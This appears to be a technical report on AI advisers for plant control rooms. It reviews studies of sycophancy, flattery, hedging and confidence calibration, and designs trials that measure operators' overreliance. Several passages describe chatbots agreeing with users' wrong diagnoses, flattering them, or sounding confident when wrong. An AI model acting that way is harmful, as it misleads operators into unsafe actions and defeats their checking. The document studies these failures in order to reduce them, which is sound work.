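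In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that whether people stop listening to an adviser that is often wrong depends on feedback. Participants discussed five hard reasoning questions with a chatbot, which in one condition argued for the wrong answer to each of the first four. When participants did not learn the correct answers, this chatbot still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. When they did learn them, the figures were 21% and 67%.

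Flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with successful persuasion. The researchers did not control which chatbots flattered, so flattery may have accompanied other things that persuaded people. The evidence on feedback is stronger, and it matters for plants because an operator may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong if the process recovers anyway.

| Experiment | What differed | Result |
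|---|---|---|
| Pak and colleagues | Polite or neutral answers | Fewer wrong answers accepted with politeness |
| Yazan and colleagues, factual questions | Warm or neutral answers | More agreement with wrong answers; no detectable change in accuracy |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood barrier | Warm or neutral tone, tailored or untailored explanations | No detectable change in decisions, and no correct answer |
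| Bo and colleagues | Agreement with users' mistakes or correction of them | Much more overreliance and worse performance with agreement |
| Batista and Griffiths | How the chatbot chose examples, and whether it praised | Fewer correct discoveries when examples fitted the user's theory |

The evidence that sycophancy harms people's decisions is stronger than the evidence that a friendly tone does. However, training a model to be warm made it more sycophantic.

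### An operator with the wrong diagnosis

None of these experiments used plant faults, so the following case is an inference. In the reactor with the frozen position sensor described earlier, the cooling valve has opened, but the reading has stayed at 35%. The operator has seen this valve stick before. They tell the adviser that it has stuck again and that they are about to open the bypass.

A sycophantic adviser agrees and points out that the reading has not changed for ten minutes, as it would if the valve were stuck. But a frozen sensor would produce the same reading. The adviser does not mention the flow meter, which shows plenty of water reaching the reactor's jacket. Like the participant who received 8-10-12, the operator now has accurate information that cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

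Suppose the operator thinks there is a 60% chance that the valve has stuck and a 40% chance that the sensor has failed. If they assume that the adviser's diagnosis is independent of their own and right 90% of the time, a matching diagnosis should raise their confidence in a stuck valve to 93%.

The adviser's agreement is much weaker evidence if the adviser would also have endorsed a wrong diagnosis. Batista and Griffiths cite a test in which seven families of models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 64% of the time on average. If the adviser agrees with 64% of wrong diagnoses and 99% of correct ones, the operator's confidence should rise only to 70%. The diagnosis then has a 30% chance of being wrong, but the operator thinks the chance is 7%. Checking the flow meter therefore seems less than a quarter as valuable to the operator as it is.

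The adviser's agreement could also mislead the rest of the crew. A colleague who reads the conversation would see two opinions that a valve is stuck, although the second just repeats the first.

An adviser should still give some weight to operators' views, because operators know things about the plant that its instruments do not record. The test materials in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attribute the same answer to the user, another person or an expert, which suggests a way to separate reasonable updating from sycophancy. If an adviser accepted "the valve has stuck" more readily from the operator than from an equally qualified colleague, it would be responding to who was asking rather than to what they knew.

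Operators could also ask what might explain the reading before they offer a theory, which would give a sycophantic adviser nothing to agree with. In pilot studies by Bo and colleagues, the two chatbots behaved similarly when students asked open-ended questions such as what was wrong with the code. But open-ended questions would not make a warm model as accurate as the original, because the warm models also made more errors when users had suggested no answer.

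## Experiments with confident and hedged wording

An operator who asks an open-ended question still has to decide whether to check the answer. Hedges could help if they appeared when the adviser was more likely to be wrong. People respond strongly to hedges in experiments, but language models often sound certain about wrong answers. Hedges that appear at random make people reject good advice as well as bad.

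### Calibration

An adviser's stated confidence in an answer is calibrated if it equals the probability that the answer is right. Engineers can test this on a set of answers by checking whether about nine in ten of those given with 90% confidence were right. A single outcome isn't enough. If an adviser is 90% confident that a valve has stuck and the valve turns out to be fine, the adviser may have been overconfident, or this may have been the one case in ten that a calibrated adviser would get wrong.

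Researchers often sort answers into bands by stated confidence and calculate

expected calibration error = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |average confidence − share right|,

where *n* is the number of answers in a band and *N* is the total. Zero is a perfect score, but it can hide serious overconfidence. Suppose an adviser gives 1,000 diagnoses, all with 95% confidence:

| Faults | Diagnoses | Right | Share right |
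|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 950 | 926 | 97.5% |
| Rare | 50 | 24 | 48% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The calibration error is zero, but the adviser is wrong about more than half of the rare faults, which account for 26 of its 50 mistakes. An operator with time to check only 50 diagnoses would find two or three mistakes by choosing at random. If the adviser had stated 48% confidence for rare faults and 97.5% for common ones, the operator could have checked the 50 low-confidence diagnoses and found 26 mistakes.

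A second measure, discrimination, captures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An adviser that is always 95% confident scores 50%, no better than chance. Stating separate confidence figures for common and rare faults would raise the score to about 75%.

A hedge works like an alarm about the advice, so the formula for an alarm's positive predictive value also applies to it. If an adviser hedges equally often on right and wrong recommendations, a hedged one is no more likely to be wrong than any other. Hedging on every recommendation, or on a random half of them, therefore gives no information about which ones are wrong. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and the adviser hedges on 60% of those but only 10% of the right ones, a hedged recommendation has a 24% chance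 of being wrong and an unhedged one about 2%.

### Hedges in a medical quiz

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 American crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. Three groups saw answers from a fictional search engine, which the researchers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. Four answers were right and four were wrong. In two of these groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge. The hedge was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems"). A fourth group had no AI. All four groups could search the internet.

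| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") significantly reduced agreement with the system and willingness to use it, and increased accuracy. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear") had no significant effect on any of the three. But the two kinds did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so this is weak evidence that first-person hedges work better. Neither kind changed people's views of the system's ability or honesty.

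The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong. They probably improved accuracy because half of the AI's answers were wrong, so almost anything that made people more doubtful would have helped. This explanation does not apply to an adviser that is right 95% of the time.

An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues looked at right and wrong answers separately. In the group that saw impersonal hedges, people accepted 67% of wrong answers without a hedge and 52% of those with one. They rejected 5% of right answers without a hedge and 17% of those with one. If operators reacted in the same way to 1,000 hedged recommendations, of which 5% were wrong, the hedges would prevent about 8 acceptances of wrong advice and cause about 111 rejections of right advice. If 24% were wrong, as in the example above, the hedges would prevent about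 36 and cause about 89. In both cases the hedges would cause more mistakes than they prevented, but rejecting good advice may only mean a delay while the operator checks, whereas acting on bad advice can damage the plant.

### What people infer from an explanation

A model's internal probabilities may contain useful information about its accuracy that its wording does not convey. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the probability a model assigned internally to its answer with people's estimates of how likely the answer was to be right. In total, 301 people judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. They saw the models' explanations but not the internal probabilities.

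With ordinary explanations, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates scored only 59% to 60% on discriminating between the two, while the models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, so the models had information that would have helped.

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how certain the explanations sounded and how long they were. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. People were more confident in an answer with a longer explanation, but no better at judging whether the answer was right. An operator who asks an adviser to explain a diagnosis more fully might therefore become more confident in it without getting any new evidence.

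The researchers then selected the trials in which the explanation's wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they rarely knew enough to replace a wrong answer with a right one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A good hedge can help an operator judge when to doubt a diagnosis, but the operator still needs a flow meter or other evidence to find the correct one.

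### Later tests of confidence and tone

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) adapted the medical quiz to test numbers instead of verbal hedges. The 192 people in the final sample had degrees but no medical jobs, and each saw eight answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. Another saw a single percentage for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw the model's less certain words highlighted in red.

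None of these displays significantly improved people's accuracy. The single percentage did not significantly change how often they agreed with the model, but the red highlighting increased agreement from 67% to 73%. With the diagram, people clicked on cited links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any measure of uncertainty, and they searched the web less. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking.

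This does not show that numbers are useless. The percentages came from the model's own estimates, which the researchers did not select for accuracy because they wanted to test uncertainty displays as they are. The groups also differed in how the uncertainty was calculated and drawn, so the experiment compares complete displays, not just levels of detail.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested confident wording more directly. They took a model's explanations of moral dilemmas, removed a necessary step from some, and added contradictions or invented details to others. They also changed a few words to make each explanation sound hedged, neutral or confident. Each of 800 crowdworkers then read the explanation for one dilemma and said whether it contained an error.

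People reported an error in 50% of hedged explanations, 47% of neutral ones and 41% of confident ones. The wording hardly changed their trust or their agreement with the verdict. This supports the worry that a confident adviser could make people check less without changing their answers to a trust questionnaire. However, the percentages seem to include explanations without errors, because people reported an error in about 58% of the flawed explanations on average. With confident wording, people may therefore have raised fewer false alarms as well as missed more real errors.

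Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. People caught 39% of them, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details. Confident wording also had its largest effect on missing steps. An adviser makes this kind of error when it concludes from a position sensor that a valve has stuck but never mentions the flow meter.

### Words, numbers and explanations compared

The two medical quizzes provide enough detail to compare each format's benefits with its drawbacks. For verbal hedges, the table compares unhedged and hedged answers within the same group. For the other formats, it compares people who saw no measure of uncertainty with people who saw one.

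| Format | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge | 56% → 48% | 8% → 11% |
| Impersonal hedge | 67% → 52% | 5% → 17% |
| One percentage for the answer | 52% → 55% | 17% → 23% |
| Explanation with a percentage for each step | 52% → 52% | 17% → 18% |
| Uncertain words in red | 52% → 57% | 17% → 11% |

Verbal hedges seem best at keeping people from accepting wrong advice, but this comparison between words and numbers isn't fair because Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, while Villavicencio and colleagues used a model's own estimates. In the second quiz, the changes for right and wrong advice did not differ significantly between formats, but with 48 people in each group, the quiz could easily have missed a moderate effect.

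Explanations without any measure of uncertainty are harder to place in the table. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time, but that figure combines right and wrong advice. An explanation's content probably matters more than its length. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones, which none of the formats in the table did. People can check a source, although a broken or irrelevant link would not help.

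Removing words such as "definitely" may not be enough to prevent overreliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". But Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, note that people rely even more on plain answers with no expression of certainty. An operator may therefore treat "cooling valve FV-101 has stuck" as confident.

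### Whether models' confidence matches their accuracy

Rathi and colleagues asked three models from 2024 to answer about 7,500 exam questions in each of five languages and to say how certain they were. When the models expressed strong certainty, GPT-4o was wrong 15% of the time, and two sizes of Llama 3.1 were wrong 39% and 49% of the time. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain. The Llama models were about equally accurate whether they hedged or not, so their hedges gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct.

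GPT-4o was less accurate in Mandarin than in English, but its wording was more certain. It answered 76% of the questions correctly in Mandarin and 81% in English, and it expressed strong certainty in 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English ones. Of these strongly certain answers, 18% were wrong in Mandarin and 11% in English. Mandarin speakers tend to use stronger expressions than English speakers, so the model may have been following the habits of the language. The comparison gives some idea of what happens outside familiar cases, but exam questions cannot show how a model would respond to a rare plant fault, which is unfamiliar in a different way.

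Newer models get more exam questions right, but that does not make their confidence a good guide to the remaining mistakes. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) concludes that a model's reported confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is right. Park and colleagues found that six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used words of certainty more often than hedges. This alone does not show overconfidence, since a model that is usually right should usually sound certain.

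*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes two earlier findings that matter more for an upset. In one, models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. In the other, models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. An adviser with the same tendency would give operators less information about uncertainty during a severe upset, when they need it most.

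### Confidence and warmth together

In *Rel-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) varied warmth and confidence in the same experiment. Fifty people played a trivia game in which they saw only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. One version of the AI also began half of its answers with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!"

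Greetings increased reliance by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Confidence had a much larger effect in a second experiment by the same researchers, in which people relied on about 95% of strongly worded answers and 10% of weakly worded ones. The participants never saw the answers themselves, so they had little to judge by except the wording. An operator who could compare a diagnosis with the plant's instruments would probably react less strongly to the wording. The main results also do not show whether greetings affected hedged answers differently from confident ones. Friendliness might weaken the warning in "I'm not sure", or it might make an operator more willing to investigate.

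Yazan and colleagues' experiments with warm chatbots did not vary confidence separately. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) included both warm phrases and expressions of confidence, but it compared dialects. Nobody seems to have reported the combined effect of warmth and confidence, which a designer would need to know.

In their second experiment, Zhou and colleagues also found that a hedge's effect depends on what else the adviser has written. People relied on moderately confident phrases about five percentage points more when the AI's other answers were hesitant than when they were certain. If an adviser hedges all the time, "I'm pretty sure the valve has stuck" may therefore sound like strong evidence.

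### From quiz questions to a plant upset

A hedge is useful only if the operator has time to act on it. In the quiz by Kim and colleagues, people took about two minutes per question, and an impersonal hedge added about 23 seconds. At the threshold of an alarm flood, 23 seconds is more than a third of the time an operator has for each alarm, so the operator might notice the hedge but be unable to act on it in time.

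Time pressure could also make people rely on the adviser even after they have begun to doubt it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a chatbot's answers and had 77 people use it for three timed tasks. Some of those who relied on it most hesitated and asked follow-up questions, but still accepted the wrong answer. Looking at another instrument is a better check than asking the adviser whether it is sure.

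An operator may also need to decide that nobody yet knows what is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people almost stopped withholding answers when they could ask an AI for advice. Paying them ten cents for a right answer and charging them ten cents for a wrong one did not significantly change how often they withheld an answer. The effect may be smaller in a plant, where the stakes are far higher and operators have procedures for making the plant safe before they know the cause. An adviser that always offers a diagnosis could still discourage them from using those procedures.

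Operators have advantages that most quiz participants lacked, because they know the equipment and can check a doubtful diagnosis against a specific reading instead of relying on a general web search. The students who used graded alarms also responded sensibly to different levels of certainty after practising with accurate alarms. Calibrated hedges might therefore improve operators' decisions more than those of the people Steyvers and colleagues studied.

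Confident wording probably discourages checking in control rooms too, and hedges probably make operators more cautious. The percentages from the medical quizzes should not be applied there, because half of the quiz answers were wrong and a usable adviser would make far fewer mistakes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a design closer to an operator's situation. Participants choose between using an AI's answer and doing more research, and when time runs out, the evidence and the explanation disappear and they have to decide. With plant faults and realistic error rates, the same design could test whether a hedge makes operators check the flow meter or only makes them hesitate.

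## Designing and testing an adviser for a control room

No experiment has found a form of message that gets plant operators to reject an AI adviser's wrong advice while still accepting its correct advice. Designers must therefore rely on results from students, crowdworkers and other professionals, and use judgement to fill the gaps. The design below is for an adviser that diagnoses faults and recommends actions. It omits wording that contains no information about the plant and uses the space for readings that could disprove the diagnosis.

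### A message the operator can check

In the reactor example, the temperature has risen, the controller has signalled the cooling valve to open fully, and the position reading has stayed at 35%. The adviser could display this:

| Part of the message | Text |
|---|---|
| Possible causes | Cooling valve FV-101 stuck at 35%, or its position sensor failed |
| Fits both causes | Position reading unchanged for 6 minutes |
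| Against a stuck valve | Cooling-water flow FT-101 is 52 m³/h; a valve open 35% passes about 20 |
| Action | Leave bypass HV-102 closed while FT-101 stays above 45 m³/h. Send a field operator to inspect FV-101 |
| Live trend | Opens FT-101 and the reactor temperature for the last 30 minutes |
| Accuracy | No validated figure for this fault |

The message has no greeting, praise or "definitely". It names the sensor in doubt, which gives the operator something to act on, unlike a general "I'm not sure".

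The most useful reading is one that would differ depending on the cause. In the earlier example, the chances were 60% for a stuck valve and 40% for a failed sensor, and the unchanged position reading cannot shift them. A normal flow reading might appear 2% of the time with a stuck valve and 95% of the time with a failed sensor. Such a reading should cut the chance of a stuck valve to 0.6 × 0.02 / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.95), or about 3%.

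A language model should not choose which readings to display, because a sycophantic one might pick those that support the operator's theory. Engineers can list in advance the readings that distinguish each fault from the most likely alternatives, and ordinary software can fetch them every time. The adviser should also make its diagnosis before it receives the operator's.

The link to the live trend lets the operator see the instrument's readings instead of the adviser's description of them. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the American cybersecurity agency and eight other agencies, recommends training staff to validate AI output with alternative sensors. It also favors designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to it. In such a design, the adviser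 works from a copy of the data, which may be late or incomplete, so the link should open the trend in the control system. The trend also needs to come from a different sensor, because a link to the stuck gauge at Buncefield would have shown the operators only the reading they already had.

The adviser should state a percentage only where tests on the same kind of fault support it. Engineers would need 59 correct diagnoses in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that its accuracy is at least 95%. They may have enough cases to test this for a common pump fault, but probably not for a rare one. Where they do not, the adviser should say "no validated figure".

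Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe systems that explain the alternatives when the system's confidence is low and only the top answer when it is high. This would save operators reading time during a process upset, but they would see no alternatives when the adviser is confident and wrong. A control-room adviser should name the main alternative whenever a mistake could be dangerous, however confident it is.

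Sometimes the adviser should send no message. If an alarm has one likely cause and a written response, a paragraph from the adviser only adds reading. During an alarm flood, one message per alarm would double the number of things to read. But an operator may take silence to mean that all is well, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did, so the screen should show that the adviser is running and list any faults or sensors it is not monitoring.

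### Committing to a diagnosis first

An operator who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the adviser's has to look at the plant first. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing, because they stop people from quickly accepting advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people who chose ingredient substitutes to lower the carbohydrate in meals. Participants made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion in one version, had to wait for the suggestion in another, and saw it only on request in the third.

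Together, the three versions reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A plant that asked operators which design they liked could easily choose one that was less effective at reducing overreliance.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-ray images with an AI tool, and some had to record a provisional finding before they saw the AI's. Those who did so were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Control room operators who commit to a diagnosis first could similarly stick to it despite good advice and consult the crew less.

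The extra step did not make the radiologists slower overall, perhaps because they had to examine the image anyway. An operator handling a process upset may not have time for it. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles and found that time pressure changed which kinds of AI assistance were most useful. The result from unhurried radiologists may therefore not hold during an alarm flood.

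Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off in having operators commit to a diagnosis. Suppose that recording the diagnosis takes 20 seconds, 5% of recommendations are wrong, and the step lowers the rate at which operators accept wrong recommendations from 30% to 20%. For every 200 recommendations, it then prevents one unsafe action and takes about 67 minutes of operators' time. If it also lowers acceptance of correct recommendations from 95% to 92%, operators wrongly reject nearly six more of those 200. The step is worthwhile if the unsafe action could rupture a vessel, but not if it would only waste some steam.

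When alarms arrive just fast enough to count as an alarm flood, 20 seconds is a third of the time available for each one. The adviser should therefore ask the operator to commit to a cause only before actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse, and it should never delay a step that a procedure requires immediately. The operator could choose from a short list of causes that includes "don't know". The adviser should not pass this choice to the language model, because the model's answer may then simply repeat it.

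Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues also note that an interface without friction can give users the impression that nobody needs to check the output. Friction helps only in the right place, though. An extra click before opening the bypass may make an operator think, but operators will probably skip the flow trend if seeing it takes an extra click.

### What operators should know beforehand

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested different ways of briefing people before they use an AI system. Participants selected job applicants with the help of a dashboard. Some received general information about the system, some learned that it could make errors, and some learned that they were responsible for the decision. Those who learned about possible errors checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly, but those who learned about their responsibility did not.

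More thorough checking was associated with better choices of applicants, although this correlation does not prove that checking caused the better choices. The researchers also recommend showing less aggregated data. In a control room, that would favour individual readings over a single "health score" for the reactor.

Recruitment is very different from plant operation. Warning operators is probably worthwhile, but the AutoCAMS results suggest that it is a weak substitute for letting them see the adviser fail in training. Reminding operators that they are accountable may only establish who to blame.

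### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that they reduce acceptance of wrong advice. The order is a judgement, and nobody has tested any of these measures with working plant operators and a language model.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let operators see the adviser fail in training | 5% of AutoCAMS students followed a wrong diagnosis after seeing an earlier one, against 20% of the others | Only eleven errors in total, and no test after a long delay |
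| 2 | Show readings for and against the diagnosis | Sources reduced reliance on a language model's wrong answers and increased it on right ones | No plant faults or alarm floods |
| 3 | Ask for a diagnosis before showing the advice | Less overreliance in the meal experiment | Radiologists also accepted less right advice |
| 4 | Show confidence only where tests support it | Students made fewer wrong decisions with accurately graded alarms | Too few test cases for rare faults |
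| 5 | Tell operators about the adviser's errors | More thorough checking in the recruitment experiment | Warnings did not prevent errors in AutoCAMS |
| 6 | Use plain wording | People agreed more often with a warm chatbot's wrong answers | Formal politeness had the opposite effect elsewhere |
| 7 | Link to the live trend | Students checked slightly less when a check took longer | A small effect, and opening a trend is not the same as understanding it |
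| 8 | Stay silent when an alarm suffices | Students checked less when they had an extra task | No test of silence itself |

Plain wording ranks sixth in the table, but it is still worth including because it costs nothing. The table also omits a stronger argument for it. Retraining models to be warm made them less accurate, so a plant that avoids a trained persona may get fewer wrong diagnoses in the first place.

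### A trial with fixed technical content

A trial has to give operators the same advice in different tones to find out whether tone changes what they do. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) offer a good starting point in *Experiment data*. They built a simulated formaldehyde plant and tested 92 people in four groups. The first group had an ordinary alarm system, and the second had a version that filtered out less important alarms. The third also had procedures on a screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had those tools plus an AI system that recommended actions.

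Each participant handled three faults in scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In one, nitrogen stopped flowing to a tank and the pressure fell. In another, adjusting the cooling water failed to fix a heat-recovery fault, and the participant had to consult a supervisor and protect the reactor. The simulator recorded the text of each recommendation, whether the participant adopted it, and which plant screens they opened, which are almost exactly the records needed for a trial of an adviser's tone.

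In the experiment, the researchers asked most participants about the state of the plant at set times, but asked the AI group right after specific actions, so differences in the answers could reflect the timing of the questions. In a trial of tone, every group should get the same questions at the same points in a scenario.

The trial would have four groups, one for each combination of warmth and confidence:

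| | Plain statement | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Diagnosis and action only | "There is no doubt" added |
| Warm | Greeting and encouragement added | Both added |

Engineers would write every message beforehand so that the model could not change the diagnosis along with the tone. Each version would give the same equipment, readings and actions in the same order. The neutral messages would include filler, such as "Message 14, unit 3, console 2, 02:13", so that they took as long to read as the others. Afterwards, operators would rate how warm and how confident the adviser seemed, because the trial would not have tested tone if they noticed no difference.

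Each scenario would exist in a version with right advice and a version with wrong advice, and each version would appear in all four tones across the group. The wrong advice should include different kinds of mistake:

- a diagnosis based on a failed sensor
- a correct diagnosis with the wrong action
- a fault that the adviser does not report at all

For each piece of wrong advice in the trial, the operator should be able to check at least one reading that contradicts it. Otherwise, operators could catch the error only by luck. A few correct recommendations should come with a misleading instrument reading, since checking can also lead operators to reject good advice. After the trial, the researchers must tell operators which advice was wrong so that they don't apply false lessons at the plant.

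### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what a plant needs to know.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acceptance | Share of wrong recommendations that operators act on |
| Wrongful rejection | Share of right recommendations that operators reject or leave until too late |
| Checking before action | Share of recommendations for which the operator first opens a reading that can distinguish the likely causes |
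| Time to recovery | Time from the start of the fault until the process returns to its safe range and stays there for five minutes |

Researchers should decide before the first session what counts as accepting a recommendation. If the adviser recommends opening the bypass to 20% and the operator tries 5% to see what happens, that may be a sensible test or a partial acceptance. A fixed rule, such as counting anything over half the recommended change as acceptance, stops the researchers from deciding after they know the result.

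The trial should also stop some scenarios just after the decision and ask participants what the flow meter showed, because some AutoCAMS students opened the right readings without taking them in.

Some crews will not recover the plant before it shuts down or the session ends, so an average recovery time over successful runs alone would make an adviser whose users often fail look better than it is. It is better to report the share of all runs that have recovered after 5, 10 and 15 minutes.

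### Telling agreement from judgement

If a warm adviser's users accept more wrong advice, they may have become worse at recognising it, or just more willing to accept everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, can separate the two. Let *H* be the share of right recommendations that operators accept and *F* the share of wrong ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(97.5%) is about 1.96. Then

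sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2.

Higher sensitivity means operators are better at telling right advice from wrong. A negative criterion means they lean towards accepting advice, and the more negative it is, the stronger that tendency.

With invented results, the calculation looks like this:

| Adviser | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion |
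|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 95% | 30% | 1.64 + 0.52 = 2.17 | −(1.64 − 0.52) / 2 = −0.56 |
| Warm | 97% | 45% | 1.88 + 0.13 = 2.01 | −(1.88 − 0.13) / 2 = −0.88 |

(The sensitivities come from unrounded values.) Most of the change is in the criterion. If only the criterion had changed, operators would have accepted about 42% of wrong advice, so the drop in sensitivity accounts for only about three of the fifteen extra percentage points. This would suggest that warmth had made operators more inclined to agree without much affecting their ability to spot a mistake. A step that makes operators pause before accepting advice might then help more than extra training in fault diagnosis.

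Whether the warm adviser is worse overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Among 1,000 recommendations of which 5% are wrong, the warm version leads to 19 fewer wrongful rejections and 7.5 more unsafe acceptances. It is worse overall if an unsafe acceptance does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, which is very likely in a plant where a rejection usually causes a delay.

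Researchers should estimate sensitivity with a single statistical model of all the decisions rather than calculate it for each operator and average the results. Averaging fails if an operator accepts every right recommendation, because *H* is then 100% and *z* is infinite. The model can also allow for differences in how trusting operators are and how hard faults are.

### How many operators

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe acceptance from 30% to 45%, at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the trial needs about 162 independent decisions about wrong advice. Decisions by the same operator are not independent, since a trusting person tends to accept one wrong recommendation after another. If each operator makes *m* such decisions and their correlation is *r*, the number of decisions has to increase by a factor of

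1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

With ten decisions per operator and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. Each arm then needs about 455 decisions, or 46 operators. More decisions from each operator help less and less:

| Wrong recommendations per operator | Operators needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 163 |
| 2 | 98 |
| 5 | 59 |
| 10 | 46 |
| 20 | 39 |

The four-group design tests both warmth and confident wording on the same operators. With 23 in each group, 46 see a warm adviser and 46 do not, and the same 92 are also split evenly between confident and plain wording. But 92 operators would be too few to show reliably whether warmth weakens or strengthens the effect of confident wording. Detecting a 15-point difference in that effect between warm and other advisers would take about four times as many people, roughly 370.

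Showing that warmth is harmless would also take far more people. If both tones led to 30% unsafe acceptance, a trial with 46 operators per arm would typically leave an uncertainty of about ten percentage points either way in the difference between them. Ruling out a five-point rise, with 80% power and a one-sided test, would take about 290 operators per arm. A plant that wants a plain adviser need not wait for such a trial, because leaving out the greetings has no obvious safety drawback. A supplier who wants to include them should provide the evidence that they are harmless.

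Training can make an effect of tone harder to detect. If operators have already seen the adviser fail, unsafe acceptance with a neutral adviser may be nearer 5% than 30%, and detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% takes about 435 independent decisions per arm. Researchers should still train the operators as the plant would, because its managers need to know whether tone affects trained operators.

### Crossovers, rare faults and crews

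In a crossover trial, each operator uses both advisers, and half start with the warm one. This compares each operator with themselves, so differences between trusting and sceptical operators matter less. With the same correlation and five wrong recommendations in each tone, the trial would need about 26 operators in total instead of 92.

The saving from a crossover design depends on the first half of the session not affecting the second, which is doubtful here. An operator who catches a wrong diagnosis from the neutral adviser will probably be more careful with the warm one. An operator who notices the change in tone may also guess what the trial is testing. A crossover is therefore better suited to comparing layouts or wording in early development than to a final test of tone.

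Even separate groups do not solve the problem of the first error, which is the most dangerous and which each operator can meet only once. With 46 operators per arm, an analysis of first errors alone would have about a 32% chance of detecting the rise from 30% to 45%. The trial should report first errors separately, but testing them properly would require 163 operators per arm.

Realistic error rates also make testing slow. If 5% of the advice is wrong, each operator has to receive 200 recommendations to encounter ten mistakes. At one recommendation every five minutes, that takes nearly 17 hours in the simulator, or more than 1,500 hours for 92 operators. Researchers could save time by making a quarter of the advice wrong, but operators would soon notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work.

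A compromise is to spread the trial over ordinary training days. Operators would use the adviser in every exercise for a year or more, and it would occasionally give a wrong recommendation. Sites could pool their results if they used the same scenarios. The trial would take longer, but it would also show whether a warm tone loses its effect once operators are used to it.

Three people who discuss a recommendation and make one decision as a crew count as one decision-maker, so a trial with 46 crews in each of two arms needs 276 people. Recording each member's view before the discussion would help show whether the crew caught a mistake or talked one member out of a correct objection. But recording a view is also a form of commitment and could itself reduce overreliance, so some crews should work without this step.

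### Comparing complete systems

A trial with fixed messages cannot show whether giving a model a friendly persona makes its diagnoses worse. To test this, engineers have to compare complete systems that each write their own advice.

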